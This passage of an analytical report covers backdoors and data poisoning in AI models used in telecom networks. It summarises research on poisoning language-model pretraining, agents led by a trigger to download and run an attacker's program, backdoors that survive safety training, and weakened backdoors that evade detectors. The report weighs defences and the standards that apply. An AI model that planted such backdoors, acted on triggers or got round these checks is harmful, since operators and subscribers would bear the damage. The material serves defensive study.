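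In this example the victim supplies the trigger. An attacker who wants to choose when the backdoor activates could instead put a trigger in text that an agent will read, such as a customer complaint. RAN Guardian reads public directories and social media, so outsiders can write some of its input. Geelen says the agent automatically verifies what it collects, but a check that an event is real would not reject a real event with a trigger in its name. There is no sign that RAN Guardian has a backdoor, but its design makes a trigger easier to deliver than the false KPIs that an xApp attack needs.

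### How much poison it takes

An attacker may need only a few hundred documents to plant a backdoor in a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

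The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, as Manoj and Blum's theory would predict. Collecting more clean configurations would therefore be a weak defence for the operator in the example above.

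Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, but earlier work gave reason to expect that some would. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then gave them standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, training on human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. Larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors. However, as Souly and colleagues point out, Hubinger and colleagues did not plant these backdoors during pretraining.

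Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested the whole sequence with agents that type commands into a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and kept all later training clean. The poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose that a trigger called for a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string the attacker has to plant. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which a victim's own request might include. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

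| Model size (parameters) | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Models trained without the poisoned data never produced the command, so the backdoor caused these results. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

The 92.7% figure overstates the risk for a tool that writes one draft per request, because it counts a request as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce that figure (1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93). The attack also needed roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than the gibberish backdoor. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked for only 1.4% of requests, again with 32 attempts each, in a single training run.

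These tests also always used the same command, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to the system it runs on. A fixed line in a router configuration resembles what they tested, but a setting chosen to harm a particular network would be harder to plant.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never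 otherwise.

The effect also appeared in three other tests:

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B writes like a 19th-century person after learning outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-8B gives misaligned answers, such as harmful ones, after learning to cheat on tasks | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| A small image classifier misreads digits from classes that were never poisoned | 9.8% | 60.5% |

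Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned data, the trigger always appears together with the task, so the learner can't tell which of them goes with the unusual behaviour. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger resolve the ambiguity. The model predicts the strength of the backdoor, *L*, as a share of the original behaviour:

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

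Here *n*ₚ and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures their similarity from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists connecting the behaviour with the task and with the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples gives 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) = 0.76. With unrelated clean data, *q* is 0 and *L* stays at 0.03. Consistent with this, replacing the clean lists with general instructions in the German test reduced the effect to zero.

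An operator's own configurations would supply this contrast, because they resemble the poisoned examples but lack the trigger. A contractor's data could therefore seem harmless when tested alone but create a backdoor once the operator merges it with the rest of the training data. The danger is greatest when the poisoned examples contain nothing visibly wrong. In the image test, the trigger worked almost every time on the directly poisoned classes, with or without clean data, so the Northgate attack probably wouldn't depend on this effect.

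In the language tests, the researchers used two small models and poisoned data built for the purpose, and they almost always trained only a small set of added parameters. It isn't known whether the effect occurs in larger models or with the mixed data an operator would collect.

### Evidence from telecom models

No one appears to have published an experiment that plants a backdoor in a language model built for telecommunications. The case for concern is based on work with general models. *Trustworthy GenAI over 6G* (2025) names data poisoning and backdoors as threats to large telecom models, and Bose and Adyapak observe that most security research on language models is not tailored to the industry.

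The closest experiment is *SafeCOMM* (2025), which found that fine-tuning on telecom data noticeably weakened models' safety behaviour, measured partly with a new set of harmful requests about networks. Nobody had poisoned the data, so this was a side effect of ordinary fine-tuning. It suggests that an operator shouldn't count on a supplier's safety training to survive fine-tuning. Even if it survived, it would be a poor defence against the Northgate attack, because it trains models to refuse harmful requests and the engineer's request is harmless.

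Findings about backdoors in general language models probably apply to telecom models to some extent, because developers usually build telecom models by training general ones further on telecom text. Attack success rates may differ, since network configurations follow stricter formats than ordinary prose and pass through more checks.

### Checking the configuration

Another program can check a configuration before it takes effect, which is an advantage over most model outputs. If the hypothetical operator has a rule that only its own management network may reach a router's login page, a program that calculates how the router would treat traffic from every possible address would reject the Northgate draft. This check would work even if nobody knew the trigger or suspected a backdoor. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* notes that many tools that translate goals into settings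 already rely on a separate checker, such as Batfish.

The checker can only enforce written rules. If the rules allow a base station any transmission power from 1 to 20 watts, a draft that sets it to 1 watt will pass, even if thousands of customers lose coverage. The backdoored xApp caused its damage in the same way, by selecting a permitted allocation. To catch such a setting, the operator needs rules about results, such as a minimum predicted coverage, and a simulator accurate enough to check drafts against them.

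The checker should also be independent of the language model that writes the policy. *NetInspector* (2026) describes the comparison of a new policy with existing security policies as the last automated checkpoint before deployment, and tests language models for both this comparison and the translation. If the same backdoored model did both, text containing the trigger could make it write a harmful policy and then approve it.

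*Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* investigates whether a model's uncertainty can be used to detect bad configurations. This might catch mistakes caused by ambiguous requests, but it is less promising against backdoors, because a well-trained backdoor may make the model produce harmful configuration lines with high confidence.

Human approval can catch a harmful setting that no rule covers, if the reviewer understands the change and has time to read it. A single bad line among 200 is easy to miss. Approval also slows agents down, and speed is part of their appeal. RAN Guardian, for example, has cut the time to manage a major event from hours to around a minute. A compromise is to require approval only for changes that could affect much of the network. Cisco has announced a feature that estimates a change's "blast radius", or how much of the network it could affect, before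 deployment, according to Converge Digest. The exposed login page at Northgate would probably score low, because it affects one router and interrupts nobody's service.

For agents, Bose and Adyapak recommend granting as few permissions as possible and validating each action before the agent calls a tool. Hu and colleagues also favour checks before the agent acts, because it eventually has to issue a command whatever the trigger looks like. A list of permitted commands would stop an agent that manages antennas from downloading a program, but not from moving capacity away from a crowded stadium, because reallocating capacity is its job. Monitoring after deployment could reveal such a change and let the operator reverse it, but an exposed login page might go unnoticed until someone used it.

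Defences that act earlier have larger gaps. Fogel and colleagues propose comparing a downloaded model's parameters with a trusted reference copy, but like the hash checks on encoders and xApps, this does not protect against a dishonest supplier. Filtering the training data is difficult because 250 poisoned documents may be enough to implant a backdoor, and they can be ordinary prose.

Removing possible triggers from the training data may be more practical. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the users' names from all their examples, German answers fell to zero in all nine settings they tried. An operator could replace site and customer names with neutral placeholders in the training data and in later requests, and have ordinary software restore the real names in the finished configuration. Northgate would then never reach the model. The attacker could still use a trigger, such as an unusual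 combination of requested features, that the operator can't remove without losing information the model needs.

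## How the cases compare, and why network models are targets

Attacks on network models differ in how hard it is to plant the backdoor and to deliver the trigger. The table compares one or two leading examples of each kind. The fourth row covers joint training, which connected cars also use for beam selection.

| Case | What the attacker must reach in training | What carries the trigger | Who can send it | Amount poisoned | Effect | Test |
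|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulation classifier, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu | Stored signals and their labels | A rotated radio signal | Anyone with a transmitter | 100 signals, stated as 10% | Wrong scheme over 90% of the time | Stored, simulated signals |
| Device fingerprinting, Zhao and colleagues | A public pretrained model | A burst of noise in the signal | In principle, anyone with a transmitter | 10% of the attacker's own signals | Wrong device 73–99% of the time | Recordings of real devices |
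| Intrusion detector, Severi and colleagues | Benign traffic that the victim records | Extra connections | Anyone who can send traffic past the detector | 0.1% or 1% | Hostile traffic passes up to 70% or 95% of the time | Stored traffic |
| Jointly trained detector, Aljumaily and colleagues | Two of ten participating sites | Three features of the traffic | Anyone who can shape those features | Half of the attack flows at the two sites | Hostile traffic always passes under plain averaging | Stored traffic, simulated sites |
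| Open RAN xApp, Lacava and colleagues | The whole training process | KPIs | An intruder in the controller or on its link to the base station | 1% or 10% of observations | 3 resource blocks instead of about 30, in 91% of decisions | Stored data, then a channel emulator |
| Semantic link, channel trigger, Wan and colleagues | The whole training process | Noise or fading | A jammer, or nobody | 1% of each batch in one test | A false image over 99% of the time | Simulation |
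| Semantic link, shared channel, Sagduyu and colleagues | The received signal and the labels | A weak waveform | Anyone with a transmitter and roughly the right timing | 10% in one test | The receiver misreads one sender's images | Simulation |
| Language model, Souly and colleagues | Text used for training | A phrase | Anyone whose text the model reads | 250 documents | Gibberish | General text, no network |

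None of these tests sent a trigger over the air. The xApp test came closest to a live network, with real waveforms passing through an emulated channel, but the researchers put the trigger in the KPIs.

The poisoning rates can't be ranked because they are shares of different things. The 10% in the fingerprinting attack is a share of data the attacker collected, and the victim's data stays clean. The 1% in the xApp attack is a share of observations in a training run that the attacker controls completely. Only the intrusion detection and language model figures measure how much of someone else's data an outsider would have to poison.

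In those two cases, one outsider could also plausibly both tamper with the training data and send the trigger, because a detector may learn from the same kind of traffic it later inspects, and a language model learns from the same kind of text it later processes. With the radio models, an outsider could easily send the trigger but would find it hard to change stored labels. The xApp's supplier fully controls training but has no obvious way to alter an operator's KPIs to set off the backdoor.

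An outsider who attacks a detector still needs some inside knowledge. Severi and colleagues gave their attacker 15% of the test data, correctly labeled, to design the trigger. A real attacker would have to find similar traffic elsewhere.

### Why an attacker might choose a network model

Networks have to accept input from strangers, which makes it easy to deliver triggers to models that read signals or traffic. An xApp instead reads measurements that the network produces, though outsiders may still have some influence over them. Lacava and colleagues cite an attack on a resource-allocation agent in which compromised phones or jammers distorted the measurements that phones report. That was an evasion attack, and nobody appears to have tested whether the same method could set measurements to the values a backdoor's trigger requires.

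Outsiders can also gain access by supplying applications. Habler and colleagues distinguish Open RAN's own management applications from third-party applications, which any company with a 5G-based service could install. A malicious third-party application would be well placed to write a trigger into the database where other xApps read KPIs.

Network models also attract attackers because they act too fast for anyone to review each decision. An xApp that receives measurements four times a second makes 1,200 decisions in five minutes. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's research group is studying dApps, which would run inside the base station's units and act in under 10 milliseconds. Lacava and colleagues warn that dApps could extend the attack surface.

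Fast decisions can also limit the damage from a backdoor. Uddin and colleagues argue that a single triggered step can cause lasting harm because each decision affects the next state of the network. In the live xApp test, however, the allocation jumped back up whenever the backdoor failed to respond, so the attacker had to keep the trigger present. Such sustained interference gives an operator time to notice the fault and switch the xApp off. With intrusion detection, a single wrong verdict may be enough for the attacker, and a missed intrusion causes no drop in performance to alert the operator.

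Reuse is a third reason to attack network models. In the Open RAN design that Habler and colleagues describe, operators deploy trained models from a catalogue, so one poisoned file could reach many sites. None of the tests in the table ran the same backdoored model at several sites. Reuse may also make a backdoor less precise, since the attacker in the fingerprinting attack can't choose which device a trigger will impersonate.

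Researchers disagree about whether customers will accept third-party models. Lacava and colleagues expect operators to buy many xApps through marketplaces. Severi and colleagues thought dishonest outside trainers were becoming less of a threat in cybersecurity because security companies had grown reluctant to trust third-party models. Both views can be right, since a company that sells intrusion detection has reason to train its own detector, while an operator may lack the money or staff to train every xApp. The supplier attack is therefore more credible for xApps and downloaded encoders than for a security company's main product.

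Finally, an attacker can aim the harm at one group while the network's averages look normal. A supplier might want to slow down a competitor's customers, for example. Whether the averages would hide this depends on what the operator averages. In the dataset behind the xApp attack, each video user received 4 megabits per second, while sensor users averaged 30 kilobits and low-delay users 10. If the three groups were equally large, video would account for 99% of the traffic:

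$$\frac{4000}{4000+30+10}=0.99$$

An 87% loss for video users would then cut the cell's total throughput by about 86%, but the combined throughput of 200 equally busy cells by only 0.4%. An operator that monitors each cell and slice separately would see the attack, but regional totals alone probably would not reveal it.

The experiments offer little direct evidence on this point because the live xApp test had only one user and the shared-channel results don't include the other sender's accuracy under attack.

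### Reasons for doubt

Researchers who build these attacks acknowledge that access to training is a serious obstacle. Lacava and colleagues call the feasibility of an attacker who can alter only the data "very limited" in Open RAN. Severi and colleagues say poisoning is often "remarkably difficult" when the data must obey strict rules, as network traffic does. After working out which feature values would fool the model, the attacker has to produce real, working connections with those values.

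*Fox in the Henhouse* (2026) weakens the first of these objections. It describes an attack on agents that train alongside policies supplied by other people. The attacker's policy takes only legitimate actions in the shared environment and has no access to the victim's parameters, rewards or observations. By corrupting 3% of the training data in this way, the attack reached a peak success rate above 90% and cut the victim's returns by 80%. The work doesn't involve a communications network. The closest equivalent would be an xApp trained in a simulator where another vendor's xApp is also acting, which is plausible because several xApps can control the same base stations.

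In attacks over the air, delivering the trigger is also difficult. An unknown phase shift can erase a trigger that relies on rotation, and a trigger waveform can fail if it arrives at the wrong time. Simulations can include these effects, but they omit any that the researchers didn't think to model.

Field tests are scarce because, as Lacava and colleagues point out, researchers can't degrade a production network without harming its subscribers. Sanon, Sant and Schotten add in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in 6G* that mobile networks have few real datasets and limited operational use of machine learning, which makes the effect of such attacks hard to estimate. Without field tests, the risk could be lower or higher than lab experiments suggest, because real channels may defeat some triggers and operators may monitor their models less carefully than researchers do.

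An attacker may also have easier options. Someone who wants to interrupt a radio link can jam it instead of tampering with a model's training months earlier. Someone who gets a malicious xApp installed may be able to exploit ordinary software flaws, such as CVE-2023-41628, a message-handling bug described in TrendAI's *Open RAN Attack of the xApps*. MITRE's FiGHT framework, a catalogue of attacks on 5G networks, already lists unauthorised access by rogue xApps.

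Alternatives such as jamming can't replace every backdoor. A jammer has to be within range and usually disrupts everyone on the channel, and engineers can trace its signal. Jamming also can't make a detector ignore one intruder's traffic or make a receiver accept one false device. A backdoor is therefore more useful to an attacker who wants a selective or quiet effect than to one who only wants a service to fail.

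Evasion is a possible substitute for a backdoor, since it needs no access to training. Sanon and colleagues sort evasion methods by how realistic they are in 6G networks and rate five as realistic. They mention backdoors as a threat but don't rate them. Their ranking is weak evidence that evasion is easier, because all five methods require full access to the model, a condition they elsewhere call the least practical.

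### When a defence is worth its cost

Doubts about the threat matter because defences cost money and reduce accuracy. Sanon and colleagues recommend weighing the probability of an attack against its cost, and borrow an example from earlier work. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on ordinary inputs, 1% of its inputs are adversarial, and it gets all of those wrong. Its overall accuracy is 0.99 × 95% = 94.05%. A more robust model is worth using only if its overall accuracy is higher than that.

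This calculation would rule out almost any defence against backdoors, because triggered inputs may be extremely rare. If they make up one input in 10,000, the ordinary model's overall accuracy is 94.99%, so a defence that lowered accuracy on clean inputs by a tenth of a percentage point would cause more errors than it prevented.

The result changes when some errors do more harm than others, as Sanon and colleagues acknowledge. For example, one triggered error, such as admitting an intruder, might do as much harm as 1,000 ordinary errors. For every 10,000 inputs, the undefended model makes about 500 ordinary errors and one triggered error, which together would do as much harm as about 1,500 ordinary errors. A defence that stopped every triggered error would then be worthwhile until accuracy on ordinary inputs fell to about 85%.

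A defence that makes sense for device authentication could therefore be wasteful for a classifier whose mistakes only delay a packet. An operator can estimate the harm from an error much more accurately than the chance that someone has planted a backdoor.

### What live networks use

The researchers trained or altered every model in the table themselves, so none of the results comes from a model an operator had in service. The results therefore don't show how many networks run similar models.

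Public evidence of machine learning in use is clearest for network operations. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian already changes the configuration of mobile sites on its own, while other operators describe agents that mostly recommend actions for people to approve. Habler and colleagues, one of whom is a Deutsche Telekom researcher, list network planning, fault prediction and forecasts of service quality among the uses of machine learning in 5G, but they don't say which operators run which models.

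Learned intrusion detection is also in commercial use. Severi and colleagues cite several security products that include machine learning, but these protect individual computers rather than a mobile operator's network. They note that the industry often prefers decision trees because they are easier to interpret, which makes the paper's results for tree-based detectors more relevant than its results for neural networks.

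Research on xApps is much easier to document than their deployment. Kirana and colleagues survey a large body of work that applies machine learning to spectrum, resource allocation and security in Open RAN, but a survey of research provides little evidence of what operators have deployed. Semantic communication is further from deployment because it still lacks the standards needed for practical use.

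None of the studies compared here cites a backdoor discovered in a deployed network model, and none of the real poisonings that NIST lists involved a trigger. This is only weak evidence that no such backdoor exists, because a successful one does not affect the model's performance on ordinary inputs, and an operator that found one might keep quiet for commercial or security reasons.

### Triggers that other people can find

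Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) showed in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* that people other than the original attacker can exploit a common type of image backdoor. Someone who has the model and some test images can build working triggers without the original trigger or any training data.

Their method first makes the classifier less sensitive to tiny changes. It repeatedly adds random noise to an image, passes the result through a denoising network, and classifies it, then takes the most common label as the answer. The researchers then search for a large change to the image that makes this smoothed classifier wrong. The change tends to resemble features of another class if the model is clean, but often contains dense spots of colour similar to those in the trigger if the model is backdoored.

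A person picks one of these spots and either copies its colour into a square patch or cuts out the spot. Patches made from a handful of images also worked on other images and were at least as effective as the original trigger. The same procedure didn't break clean classifiers, so the backdoor was responsible.

A backdoor can therefore do a network operator more harm than the planter intended. A supplier might plant one in an encoder for its own occasional use, but anyone who downloads the encoder could look for a trigger that works. Blocking the original trigger may not be enough, because other patterns can activate the same behaviour.

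The method has limits when applied to radio models. Sun and colleagues studied patches on images, and say other kinds of trigger would need other methods. A rotated signal has no suspicious spot to cut out, and few people could recognise one in a plot of I/Q samples anyway. The search also requires the model's internal parameters, which are available for a public encoder but not for a sealed xApp.

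Defenders can also use the method, which helped people recognise backdoored classifiers in a user study. Sun and colleagues argue that the analyst's time is small compared with the time needed to train and operate a classifier. An equivalent for network models would need to display signals or KPIs so that an analyst could see what was unusual.

### Backdoors designed to succeed only sometimes

Most defences tested on network models look for a strong, consistent response to a trigger. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, August 2026) examines what happens when an attacker deliberately weakens that response, lowering the attack success rate (ASR).

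The experiments began with image classifiers that had ordinary backdoors. Further training on triggered images with the correct labels weakened the backdoors, and this training stopped once the attack success rate had fallen into a chosen low range. Accuracy on clean images barely changed. Four defences that had detected the original backdoors, including Neural Cleanse and STRIP, classified the weakened versions as clean.

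Another of the four, DeBackdoor, searches for a trigger and scores how well the best one works. The scores show how closely the weakened models came to resemble clean ones:

| Images | Clean model | Ordinary backdoor | Weakened backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Small colour photos | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| Traffic signs | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

A backdoor that rarely works may still be useful, because the attacker needs only one successful input and can test inputs in advance. A dishonest supplier can keep a copy of the model, try many triggered inputs on it and send the victim only those that succeed. The defender, by contrast, has to find a pattern across many inputs.

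Riaz and Yu also measured how much more an attacker would have to change an input when the trigger alone failed. They adjusted inputs step by step until the model gave the attacker's label. This took about 30 steps for clean inputs on a clean model and about two for triggered inputs on a weakened one. They conclude that the weakened model keeps a bias towards the attacker's label. But the comparison changes both the model and the input. Testing triggered inputs on a clean model would show how much of the difference comes from the trigger, and they don't report that test.

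Another problem with the definition is that Riaz and Yu count any success rate above zero and below their limit as a low-success backdoor, even though a clean model occasionally misclassifies a triggered image as the target class. Some of the weakened models may therefore have lost most of their backdoor, in which case passing them was only a small error by the defences.

The procedure closely resembles a defence used by Sagduyu and colleagues, who also trained on triggered signals with correct labels. This reduced the attack success rate on their semantic link to roughly chance. If a bias can remain after such training, a success rate near chance doesn't prove that the defence has removed the backdoor. Checking whether it has would require the same step-by-step search on the repaired receiver.

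How much a weak backdoor matters depends on the network function. Suppose a trigger works 5% of the time. An intruder trying to pass as an authorised device has a better than even chance of getting in within 14 attempts, if the attempts are independent and the system doesn't block repeated failures. An xApp that allocated 3 blocks instead of 30 in 5% of its decisions would reduce the average allocation by only 4.5%. Backdoors that rarely work are therefore a greater concern for authentication and intrusion detection, where one success can be enough, than for allocating capacity, where the harm has to accumulate.

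Testing an input on a copy of the model would also be less reliable for over-the-air attacks, because the input would reach the victim with different noise, phase and fading. The attacker would have more control over packets or text, which arrive as sent.

Riaz and Yu tested only image classifiers. In a simulated mobile network, the tree search by Chen and colleagues found most triggers even when the triggers rarely activated the backdoor, perhaps because it looks for sequences that cause damage instead of a trigger that works consistently.

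### Standards and law

Rules on poisoned models come from both telecom standards and general AI regulation. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's specifications require developers to train models offline before deployment. Lacava and colleagues explain that this requirement is meant to prevent outages, though it also makes it harder to poison a model while it is in use. A backdoored model from a dishonest supplier can still meet the requirement. The alliance's security group, Working Group 11, includes poisoned training data and altered models in its threat analysis.

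3GPP's 5G security specification, TS 33.501, covers how network analytics functions authorise each other before sharing a trained model. This keeps unauthorised parties from supplying or fetching models, but it doesn't establish that an authorised supplier trained the model honestly.

ETSI, the European telecom standards body, addresses poisoning more directly in TS 104 223, its April 2025 specification on securing AI systems. ETSI asks developers to record where public training data came from, since they may discover poison only after training, and to release cryptographic hashes of model components. The records would help an operator trace a bad dataset and the hashes would reveal a swapped file, but neither would expose a backdoor that the developer planted.

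In the United States, NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks and its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework are voluntary. They provide terms and precautions that operators could write into contracts with suppliers.

The EU AI Act goes further for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data and pretrained components. The high-risk list includes safety components used to manage critical digital infrastructure, which might at first seem to cover many network models.

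The Act's recitals describe such components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people from physical harm, and they exclude systems used only for cybersecurity. An intrusion detector would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk class. So would an xApp that only allocates capacity, although one that protects emergency calls might qualify. The Act's clearest rule on poisoning may not cover the models whose failure would matter most to an operator's security.

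The Act entered into force in August 2024 and originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so suppliers need to check which date applies to their systems. Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under these, providers of the most capable class, called models with systemic risk, must maintain adequate cybersecurity, which could matter to an operator that builds its agents on such a model.
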